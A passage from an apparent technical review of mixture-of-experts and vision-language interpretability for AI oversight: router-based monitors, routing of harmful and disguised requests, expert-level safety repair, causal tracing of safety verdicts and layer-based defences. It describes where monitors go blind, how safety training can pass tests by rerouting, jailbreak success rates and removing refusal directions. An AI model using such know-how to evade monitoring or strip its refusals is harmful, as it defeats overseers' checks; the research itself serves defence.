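They keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and train a linear probe on only those. If a probe on one neuron does about as well as a probe on 64, one neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. If the probe's score rises slowly as $k$ grows, the concept is spread across many neurons.

### Experts against dense layers

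Herbst and colleagues used this method to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 features of computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept, and set aside a quarter for testing. They probed every layer, and every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags) and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

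The gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models was widest for probes on a single neuron. A probe on one neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as one on any larger group, while probes on dense models needed more neurons, and dense models represented some concepts poorly. Size doesn't obviously explain the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, yet it clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

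Readability also rose with sparser routing. Mixtral 8x7B, which runs 2 of the 8 experts in each layer, scored noticeably lower on readability than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. Developers have moved towards sparser routing for efficiency, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that this is also making models easier to read.

Experiments with toy models give a reason to expect some difference. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct a list of numbers, each standing for one concept. The dense network compressed 100 concepts into 20 dimensions, while the mixture-of-experts networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented more concepts than it had dimensions. The mixture-of-experts networks stayed closer to one concept per dimension, and more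 so as the number of experts grew, because concepts in different experts can't interfere with one another. The dense network reconstructed its input more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

These toy results support only part of the larger claim. Every version in that comparison had between 20% and 25% of its experts active, so the comparison shows an effect of having more and smaller experts, not of sparser routing. A further experiment did make routing sparser, but each added expert also increased the network's total capacity. Chaudhari and colleagues also measured superposition, whereas k-sparse probing measures how well concepts line up with single neurons.

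### Is the comparison fair?

Two features of the method that Herbst and colleagues used favour mixture-of-experts models. The first is that they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. They did this deliberately, to see how an expert represents a concept within its own share of the text, and they acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. But the sorting can raise the score by itself. The researchers balanced their 5,000 tokens before this filtering. Suppose that 90% of the tokens reaching some expert have the concept, and that nobody rebalances them. A probe that always answers "yes" then has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives

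$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.95.$$

On balanced tokens, the same useless probe scores 0.67. A high score for an expert's neuron may therefore partly be the router's doing.

The second is the search for the best expert. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks to search in each layer, compared with one in a dense model. The figures below are calculated from the models' published sizes, assuming that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

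| Model | Share of experts active | Networks searched | Tokens reaching each network | Tokens left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 312 | 78 |

A single-neuron probe picks the most promising neuron from each network, and the best of these sets the model's score. Qwen3 therefore has 192 times as many candidates as OLMo-7B, each with a noisier score. If every candidate's true accuracy were 80%, the best of 32, tested on 1,250 tokens each, would score about 82% by luck, while the best of 6,144, tested on 78 tokens each, would score about 95%. This example is extreme because it assumes that the neurons' errors are independent and that the same tokens are used to pick the best neuron and to score it. But the advantage from luck grows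 as routing gets sparser, so the method could produce some of the reported trend even if sparsity itself had no effect.

A fairer test would choose the expert and neuron on one set of tokens, score them on another, and search the same number of neurons in both designs. It would also count tokens that never reach the expert. That last change matters most for oversight, because a monitor on an expert's neuron gets no activation from those tokens.

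Some real difference probably remains, since the toy models point the same way without this kind of search. Its size is unknown.

### What jobs experts do

Even if an expert's neurons are harder to interpret than they look, the expert as a whole might have a recognisable function. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers spread across three models. For each expert, they found the text snippets where its weighted output was largest, gave 20 of them to a language model, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model then tried to use the description to distinguish the expert's other top snippets from those of neighbouring experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test.

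Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts specialise in small tasks, rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, one completed the endings of chemical names, and another continued lists of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

To support this claim, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of that difference is mathematical, because merging clusters can hide differences but can't create them. The sharp rise in specialisation in late layers with the number of clusters held fixed is better evidence.

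The same caution applies to the labels. They describe what an expert does when it is most active, and they were scored only on such moments. They can also be wrong in ways that would mislead an overseer. For one expert, 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", and it was labelled as completing common abbreviations. But it also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "jungle". Using this label, the second model recognised only 30% of the expert's snippets.

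The researchers also wrote test sentences for 30 experts, based only on the labels. For example, a sentence for an expert that should complete stock phrases might contain "the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels predict what an expert writes to the residual stream, but showing that the model needs the expert would require an ablation.

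Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the specialisation of neurons inside experts only partly follows the experts' boundaries. They ranked neurons in six models by how much each adds to its layer's output, using nine kinds of text that differed in subject or format. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The experts that leaned towards one kind of text made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of the neurons specific to it, but experts typically held neurons for several kinds of text. An overseer who knows that an expert ran can therefore narrow down what the model was doing, but not determine it.

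The same study found that during the original training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting even when the ranking of experts looked stable. An overseer who tracked only which experts mattered would have missed much of this change. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, hardly changed the ranking of neurons.

### What a router's scores can contain

The router's scores describe the residual stream through a narrow window. In most designs, the router is a single matrix $P$ that multiplies the token's vector $h$ (after rescaling) to give the scores $s = Ph$. A linear probe on those scores with weights $w$ computes

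$$w^\top s = w^\top P h = (P^\top w)^\top h,$$

which is the same as a linear probe on $h$ in the direction $P^\top w$. OLMoE has 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 experts per layer, so its router can pick up at most 64 directions and ignores everything else. A linear probe on the scores can't find anything that a linear probe on the stream at the same point couldn't, at least with enough training data.

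For some properties, the router scores carry nearly as much information as the residual stream. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tried to classify a model's reasoning behaviour at each token. A probe on the residual stream scored 0.658 at the best layer, and a probe on one layer's 128 router scores did about five points worse. A probe on the router scores from nine layers combined reached 0.659, using 1,152 numbers instead of the residual stream's 2,048. A monitor for this property could therefore read the router instead of the residual stream and lose little, provided it read several layers.

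Other work suggests that the router responds to more than the identity of the token, but mostly to strong features. *RouterInterp* (2026) split the residual stream into many learned features, which predicted routing better than token statistics did. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), a probe that used only the 2% of dimensions with the largest values predicted the router's first choice of expert 30% to 80% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for randomly chosen dimensions. A faint sign of danger in the residual stream might therefore not affect the choice of experts.

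Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show how much the window can hide. Tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, but tokens with very different vectors can go to the same experts too. In the late layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model was reading them. The routes separated only once the model began to answer. A monitor that read those layers at the prompt would have learned almost nothing about the request. (The researchers saw no comparable collapse in a model without reasoning training, so this may depend on how gpt-oss begins its answers.)

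Routes also depend on how a text is written. In one experiment, three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same model.

Routing could be used to flag strange inputs. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary text, the routers spread their scores more evenly across experts. But routing signals don't always carry over from one model to another. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used routing to detect made-up facts in the answers of two models. The scores below are AUROC per answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

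| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Router's uncertainty about which expert to use | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of the chosen experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Spread of the answer over many experts | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Classifier that combines routing and ordinary signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet, an existing detector that ignores routing | 0.851 | 0.901 |

When the router was uncertain, an answer was slightly more likely to be made up in OLMoE but less likely to be made up in Gemma. A rule taken from one model and applied to the other would therefore do worse than chance. The combined classifier was the best detector on both models, but it beat HaluNet by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the two detectors differ in more than their use of routing. Collecting all the signals and running the classifier made generation take about three times as long. Reading the router's scores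 alone takes little compute, but several of the signals also require the experts' outputs.

### Do harmful requests take different routes?

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found little evidence that Mixtral routes harmful requests to experts that harmless ones rarely use, which would be the most convenient pattern for a safety monitor. Mixtral has 256 experts, 8 in each of 32 layers. On average, it took 151 experts to account for 80% of the router's selections on a harmless prompt, and 154 on a harmful one.

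Siddiky also measured gradients, which show how strongly the model's prediction error would respond to small changes in the router's weights for each expert. These were far more concentrated. On harmless prompts, 52 experts accounted for 80% of the total, and on harmful prompts, 58 did. The largest values were in the final layers. But the late experts involved were largely the same for both kinds of prompt, so the concentration doesn't help to separate them. A monitor based on gradients would also have to run a backward pass through the model, which takes more computation than reading scores the model has already produced.

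The study used only 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts, and the counts above measure only how concentrated the selections were. Both groups could have a count of 151 even if they used entirely different experts. Siddiky therefore also compared the groups expert by expert and classed most experts as shared. A few were clearly selected more often for one group, but Siddiky set the cut-offs after looking at the scores, and with so few prompts the difference could easily reflect what the prompts happened to be about.

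Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, controlled for subject matter by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. For example, a request for help stealing someone's identity became one about obtaining a legal identity. They then measured how much the router's weights differed between the harmful and harmless requests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and higher the more they differ.

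| Requests compared | Divergence in routing |
|---|---|
| Harmful request and its harmless rewrite | 0.10 |
| Two random harmful requests | 0.24 |
| Two random harmless rewrites | 0.23 |
| Coding and translation | 0.41 |
| Coding and harmful requests | 0.52 |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.71 |

With two experts and base-2 logarithms, swapping weights of 0.68 and 0.32 produces a divergence of about 0.10. Making a harmful request harmless changed its route less than half as much as replacing it with another request of the same kind.

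The last two rows show that routes differ greatly between harmful requests and coding tasks, but also between coding and translation, which are both harmless. A test that made only the first comparison could mislead someone into thinking that the router detects harm. A monitor trained on harmful requests and coding tasks would mostly recognise topics, so it might flag a chemistry teacher and miss a harmful request about something ordinary.

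The response affects routing even less than the request does. Zhang and colleagues gave three models two prewritten replies to the same harmful request, a refusal and a compliant answer. In every model, the routes for these two replies differed less than a fifth as much as the routes for refusals of two different requests.

These comparisons average over all layers, tokens and experts, so they could hide a small difference that is consistent enough for a monitor to use. If harmful intent always shifted the same few scores in the same direction, a probe on the router could detect it despite a low average divergence, just as a classifier can separate vectors whose cosine similarity is high. The rewrites changed some content as well as intent, so even the 0.10 isn't purely an effect of harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't rule out experts associated with particular behaviours.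 A direct test would train one probe on the router's scores and another on the residual stream at the same layer, using matched pairs, and then try both on new topics.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) likewise conclude that refusal is unevenly distributed across these models and that counting how often each expert runs doesn't reliably locate it.

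### Safety training that repairs experts

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It starts from the concern that, in ordinary safety training, a model can learn to refuse by sending dangerous requests to experts that already respond safely, while the experts that respond unsafely stay unchanged. The model then passes its safety tests, but an unfamiliar prompt may still reach the unsafe experts.

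To test this, the team took a version of OLMoE that had gone through ordinary safety training, which could change every weight, and made it process prompts using the original model's routes. On three kinds of prompts designed to get around safety training, the share of harmless replies fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. Much of the improvement in safety therefore depended on the new routes, although some came from changes to the experts.

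Their alternative, called RASA, starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. For each expert $e$ in layer $l$, the method compares how often the router selects it:

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{plain}).$$

Training then alternates between two steps:

1. With the router frozen, the experts with the largest $\Delta$ learn to refuse the disguised requests. All other experts stay fixed.
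2. With the experts frozen, the router learns to give disguised requests the same average routing as plain ones.

The first step prevents the model from solving the problem by rerouting. The second step keeps disguised requests on familiar routes and reduces the number of harmless requests that are rerouted to experts newly trained to refuse.

After training on all three kinds of disguise, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 98–100% of the disguised requests, up from 10–47%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 100%, up from 4–9%. The models' general ability stayed about the same, but they refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous (24% for both, up from 17% for OLMoE and 5% for Qwen3). With ordinary safety training, they refused 50–97% of these questions. When an attacker adapted over several turns, even an extended version of the method produced harmless replies only about half the time.

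When the team made the RASA-trained OLMoE use the original routes, its share of harmless replies fell only to 94–96%. That comparison flatters the method somewhat. RASA keeps the routes close to the original ones, so restoring them disturbs the model less. Two further tests address the experts themselves, and they differ in strength:

- Putting the original weights back into the repaired experts cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left them at 92%. The contrast looks striking but is partly built in. Training had changed only selected experts, so most of the random ones had little or nothing to undo.
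- Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%. This is stronger evidence, because the router and all the other experts were still the original ones. About 10% to 15% of the experts, running on routes that had never gone through the new training, supplied most of the improvement.

Neither test shows that these experts were responsible for safety before the repair. The model's refusals depend on them now because the repair trained them to produce refusals. Training random experts instead increased unnecessary refusals and reduced general ability, so the selected experts are a better target for training, though perhaps not the only possible one.

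The method may be selecting experts that handle the unusual wording of disguised requests rather than experts that detect harm. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the selections were in the first 4 of 16 layers, where Wang and colleagues expect routing to depend mainly on the token itself. Poor generalisation between disguises also fits this explanation. When Qwen3 was trained on only one kind of disguise, it gave harmless replies to fewer than 20% of requests in five of the six tests on another kind. However, Liang and colleagues point out that the different disguises share far more selected experts than chance would produce.

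### Same route, different behaviour

Zhang and colleagues found that behaviour can change while the route hardly does. Liang and colleagues found that some experts can carry much of a safety behaviour. Both can be true, because a route determines which experts run but not what they compute. Take two requests $x$ and $x'$ that reach the same layer, and write $g_i$ and $g'_i$ for the weights that the router gives to expert $i$. The difference between the layer's outputs splits exactly into two parts:

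$$y - y' = \underbrace{\sum_i (g_i - g'_i)\,E_i(x)}_{\text{different route}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\big(E_i(x) - E_i(x')\big)}_{\text{same route, different output}}.$$

Someone who monitors the router sees only the weights in the first sum. Suppose a harmful request and its harmless rewrite both go to experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first sum and the divergence in routing are then both zero. But expert 1 may write 2.0 along a "harmful" direction for one request and 0.1 for the other, which after weighting adds 1.4 or 0.07 to the residual stream. A probe on expert 1 or on the stream after the layer can detect this difference. Retraining expert 1 would change the model's behavior without changing the route at this layer. The difference also passes through the stream to later routers, where it may change which experts are selected.

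For a live safety monitor, the residual stream is a better default than the router's scores because it contains both the experts' outputs and the information the router responded to. The scores are still worth logging to record which experts ran, and for some properties, scores from a few layers may work nearly as well as the residual stream.

Routing may be more useful for checking whether a model has changed. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) tracked how models routed harmful requests during further training. The routes drifted steadily away from those of the original safety-trained model, even when the new training data were harmless, and greater drift was associated with more harmful answers. The proposed defence keeps harmful requests on their original routes.

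An overseer could use the same measurement to audit a model by running a fixed set of harmful requests before and after each round of training and comparing the router's scores. Because the requests stay the same, any change in routing can't be due to a change of topic. A large change in the scores would be a reason to repeat the safety tests, but the tests may still be needed after a small one, since training can alter what an expert does without changing how often the router chooses it.

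## Where a safety judgement forms when images and text are combined

An image and a request can each be harmless but dangerous together. For example, a user might share a photo of a bicycle helmet with a small crack and ask for advice on wearing the helmet for a downhill ride. An overseer who checks the photo and the request separately will find nothing wrong with either. The danger only becomes visible where the model combines them, so how the model fuses images and text affects which hooks can reveal it.

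### Three designs and their hooks

In a *joined-token* model, the most common design, a separate encoder turns the image into a series of vectors called *visual tokens*. A small adapter converts them to the language model's format, and the model processes them in one sequence with the text tokens. In a *cross-attention* model, the image stays outside the text sequence, and extra attention components in several layers let the text tokens take information from it. A *native* model is a single network trained on mixed image and text tokens from the start.

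The usual names for these designs are not used consistently. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, call joined-token models such as LLaVA "early fusion" and cross-attention models "deep fusion". But *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls LLaVA's design "late fusion".

| Design | Where an overseer can read the image alone | Where image and text first meet |
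|---|---|---|
| Joined-token | Output of the encoder or the adapter | First attention layer of the language model |
| Cross-attention | Output of the encoder | First cross-attention layer |
| Native | Image tokens before the first layer | First attention layer of the whole network |

A cross-attention model gives an overseer the clearest control over the image, because image information can enter the text only at a known set of layers. The overseer can read what each of these layers adds, or switch them all off. In a joined-token model, any attention layer can move information from the visual tokens to the text. A native model has no separate encoder to inspect, and its image tokens carry little meaning before the first layer. These differences follow from the designs, but nearly all safety experiments used joined-token models.

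### How causal tracing works

*Causal tracing* looks for the places in a model that a verdict depends on. Its main tool is activation patching. To trace a safety verdict, researchers take two inputs that differ in one detail, one safe and one unsafe, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the safe input and store its activations.
2. They run it on the unsafe input, but at one layer and position they put in the stored activation.
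3. They let the later layers run as usual and check how far the verdict moves towards "safe".

If $P^s$ and $P^u$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the safe and the unsafe input, and $\tilde P^u$ is the probability after patching, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\tilde P^u - P^u}{P^s - P^u}.$$

Suppose the model gives the safe input a 90% probability of being safe and the unsafe one 10%. If patching one activation raises the 10% to 70%, the recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Repeating this for every layer shows where the difference between the two inputs is located at each stage. A second tool, *attention knockout*, blocks attention between chosen positions to test which route the information takes.

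### Tracing a verdict on image and text

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 117 such pairs for *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. In 57 of them, only one word of the request changes. For a photo of a railing at a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?". In the other 60, only a small region of the image changes, typically less than 3% of the picture. For example, a traffic light turns red, or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer. Two people checked that every image and every request was harmless by itself.

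The models had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it wasn't. For the image pairs, the researchers also asked a *perception question* about the edited detail, such as whether the traffic light is red.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Image pairs with both safety verdicts correct (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Image pairs with both perception answers correct (of 60) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
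| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, perception answer correct | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Handoff layer, text pairs | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, image pairs | 44 | 18 | 26 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it could still answer the question about the dangerous detail, so a failure to see the detail doesn't explain most of these errors.

Patching the pairs that the models judged correctly showed the verdict moving through three places:

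- In early layers, it depends on the changed word or image region. Patching the changed word gave almost full recovery. Patching the edited image region gave 0.34 to 0.57 on average over the layers before the handoff, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random visual tokens.
- In middle layers, it depends on the text after the changed detail. For image pairs, this text is identical in both inputs, so its activations can differ only because of what it has taken from the image. Recovery peaked at 0.59 to 0.94.
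- In later layers, it depends on the final input token, from which the model produces its answer. Patching this token did almost nothing up to a certain layer and gave a recovery of 0.91 to 0.96 from then on.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the *handoff layer* as the first layer where patching the final token gives an average recovery above 0.5. It lies 54% to 70% of the way through the three models, and is almost the same whether a word or the image is changed. In smaller Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, it lies at about the same relative depth as in the larger ones.

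Attention knockout confirmed that information from the image reaches the final token mainly through the text after the image. When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the image at every layer, at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When they instead stopped the text after the image from attending to the image, in a window of a few layers, only 24% to 56% remained. The last step is fairly concentrated in a small number of attention heads. On text pairs, blocking 20 heads removed 33% to 59% of the gap, while blocking 20 random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 9%. Most of these heads were also among the most important for image pairs.

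Answers to the perception questions also reached the final token at the handoff layer, so that layer isn't specific to safety. These models seem to use the same route to answer questions about images generally.

### One direction for text and images

At the handoff layer, a single direction in the final token's activation largely determines the verdict. This direction is the average difference between safe and unsafe inputs. The direction computed from text pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the one computed from image pairs, and each could change the verdicts on the other kind of pair. Removing the direction in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the gap between the verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92%.

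The direction might have represented the word "Yes" rather than safety, so the researchers reversed the instruction to make "Yes" mean unsafe. At the handoff layer, the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs tested on Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 on Gemma 3. InternVL3 mostly failed to follow the reversed instruction, so it could not be tested this way. Steering along the direction towards "unsafe" also raised the share of ordinary answers that warned of a risk from 42–53% to 60–82%.

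A probe trained only on text, for which labelled data are plentiful, may work less well on images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that a refusal direction computed from text only weakly separated unsafe images from safe ones in three joined-token models, because images of both kinds projected strongly onto it. When they steered Gemma 3 4B along this direction at layer 10, it refused 96.4% of safe images.

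Suppose a text-trained probe raises an alarm above a score of 1, and every image adds 3 to the score whatever it shows. A safe image then scores 3 and an unsafe one 5, so both set off the alarm. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shift from images of random colours and subtracted it, which would bring the two scores to 0 and 2. The comparison of paired images avoids the problem because the shared shift cancels out when one image is subtracted from the other. A live monitor receives one input at a time, so it has to correct for the shift.

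### Where the hazard gets lost

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined 59 missed hazards in which the model judged both images safe but correctly answered the perception question about the unsafe one. At each position, they measured how far the unsafe image moved the activations in the direction typical of correctly judged pairs.

When the model misjudged a pair, the shift in the edited region was as large as in correctly judged pairs, but the shift in the text after the image was only 9% to 20% as large. When the model was asked the perception question instead, the shift in the same text was 75% to 85% as large as in the correctly judged pairs. The visual tokens therefore contain the information, but much less of it reaches the text when the question is about safety. Attention from the text to the edited region was also lower in these cases.

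The researchers then tried to repair this step without retraining. They computed how far each visual token would push the text after the image towards "unsafe", then multiplied that text's attention to the top 10% of tokens by 32. On pairs not used to choose these settings, this recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged image pairs from 66 to 93 of 180. Four simpler methods, including shifting the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict, recovered at most 18. Even with the repair, almost half the pairs still had at least one wrong verdict.

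The results on the route and the direction also held for two newer models, Gemma 4 26B A4B and Muse Glimmer 30B, and on MSSBench, a separate benchmark whose image pairs aren't small edits of each other. The main limitation is that the models were told to judge safety and answer yes or no. A model that is simply helping a user may not form such a verdict.

### Is a late correction too late?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar route in Gemma 3 4B and 12B a month earlier, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. They used 2,000 pairs of inputs with the same text but images of different emotional tone, and measured whether the model's first word leaned towards caution or helping. Although only the images differed, replacing what the final token took from the text changed this leaning much more than replacing what it took from the image. By that point, most of the image's influence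 was in the model's representation of the text.

The two studies differ on when the final token draws on the text. In Gemma 3 12B, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that it does so mainly in layers 22 to 27 of 48. Sun and colleagues found that image information enters the text in early to middle layers, and that the final token draws on the text only in the last layers. One possible reason for the difference is that models process the mood of a picture in different layers from the danger of a specific combination of image and text. The two teams also measured the models' responses differently.

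Sun and colleagues weakened the visual tokens at the embedding layer, before any of the language model's layers had run. Their test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a correction made late in the model is unlikely to remove the image's influence cleanly. Safety scores stayed between 1.77 and 2.50 out of 5 at every token strength, compared with 2.20 for the unmodified model. Even at a strength of zero, the model scored 3.23 out of 5 for understanding the image, compared with 3.93 normally, so the intervention may not have removed the image at all.

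The October study offers better evidence. Boosting attention to the same visual tokens in later layers recovered only one of the missed hazards, but adding the verdict direction to the final token after the handoff could still reverse a verdict completely. An overseer can therefore change the answer late in the model. Knowing when to do so is difficult because, for a missed hazard, the final token had moved only 13% to 24% as far towards "unsafe" as in a correctly judged pair.

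### Two defences that depend on layers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, argue that vision-language models are vulnerable because they check for danger before fully understanding the input. They tested three 7B models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen-VL. To locate the safety check, they looked for attention heads whose removal most changed the final activations on harmful inputs. Most were in earlier layers, and removing the top five raised the attack success rate by an average of 47 percentage points on requests the models had previously refused. To locate where understanding forms, they looked for the layers where harmful and harmless inputs formed separate clusters and where decoded activations began to turn into readable words. They placed this at layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and at layer 18 in Qwen-VL.

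The defence projects activations from a safety layer onto those of the later "fused" layer, then applies a linear probe to the model's output scores. It uses the nearest suitable safety layer because distant layers represent information differently. The safety and fused layers are 13 and 15 in LLaVA and MiniGPT, and 17 and 18 in Qwen-VL.

The choice of layers made little difference. In LLaVA, projecting layer 13 gave 98.5% accuracy, and projecting either layer 12 or layer 14 gave 97.7%. In Qwen-VL, accuracy was still 95.7% with layer 7 as the fused layer and the later layer 9 projected. Reversing the order should have lowered accuracy more if the defence worked mainly by bringing later understanding to an earlier check. The two searches also used different kinds of evidence. Removing an early head can disturb every later layer, which may make early heads look more important for safety than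 they are.

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, put the important layers in the middle. When they blocked groups of layers, attacks became most successful after the loss of layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Within the LLaVA layers, disabling the feed-forward parts did more damage than disrupting attention. Their defence removes from the feed-forward activations the directions in which attacks differ most from harmless inputs. They then compared the average rate of successful attacks when they applied it at different depths:

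| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% (1–12) | 21.7% (16–24) | 23.8% (25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 12.1% (1–9) | 11.5% (10–18) | 13.8% (19–26) |

The defence worked best in the middle layers of both models, but in Qwen2.5-VL the advantage over the early layers was only 0.6 percentage points, and Fu and colleagues give no margin of error. Every attack rate they report for Qwen2.5-VL without the defence is 20% or higher, so the defence seems to have helped at any depth. Its effect on LLaVA-OneVision is less clear because they report two different rates without the defence for the same benchmark, 45.71% and 22.03%. If the layer comparison used that benchmark and the lower figure is right, applying the defence in early or late layers was slightly worse than not applying it.

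These results are compatible with a safety judgement that forms later. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the handoff at layer 20, just after the layers where the defence worked best. A correction in the middle layers can act on the text before the final token uses it. But both defensive studies used attacks whose content is mostly harmful in itself, and a model may detect that in earlier layers than a danger that exists only in the combination of image and text.

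### Sound follows a similar pattern

Many audio models also have a joined-token design, with a speech encoder in place of the image encoder. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, traced refusals in five of them. At each site, they removed the direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to refuse, as measured by its first word.

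In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 language-model layers, the average score for this leaning was 6.85. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the score by 7.10, while removing the matching direction at the audio adapter's output lowered it by 0.013. Blanking the encoder's whole output lowered the score by 4.7, so the model was still using the sound. In all five models, the largest effects were in the middle and later layers of the language model.

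A direction computed from written requests worked almost as well on speech as one computed from speech. This may be because every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how the models handle danger conveyed by tone of voice or background noise. The effect also depended on how the harmless requests were worded, shrinking from 7.10 to 1.79 at layer 16 when Foo and Lee used more natural requests instead of templated ones.

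A layer where the direction separates harmful from harmless requests well may still be a poor place for a hook that removes it. In the study, the separation at layer 8 was almost perfect, but removing the direction there lowered the score by only 0.10. A change in the first word also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction lowered the score by a similar amount in two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

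In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that signs of risk remained readable in the middle layers of audio models even when an attack succeeded. They used a detector there to switch on extra safety components in later layers, which cut the average rate of unsafe answers across six models from 17.9% to 0.4%.

### Filter, probe or output check

In the cracked helmet example, an image-only filter has just a picture of a helmet to judge. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues gave the models their 60 unsafe images with no request, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 5 and InternVL3 only 4, while Gemma 3 flagged 23. A stricter filter would catch more of them by blocking ordinary photos of helmets, traffic lights and detergent. Image filters are still needed for pictures that are harmful in themselves, but a general-purpose guard may not be enough. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that two guard models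 built around conversations were less effective on image-only tests.

A filter could instead take the image and the request together, before the main model runs. Sun and colleagues' filter, PRISM, predicts whether a safe answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as an allergy. It scored an AUROC of up to 0.978, while a linear classifier on the same kinds of image and text features scored 0.67 to 0.79. The gap suggests that a filter has to model how the two inputs interact. But PRISM's training and test examples were generated in similar ways, so it may do worse on real conversations.

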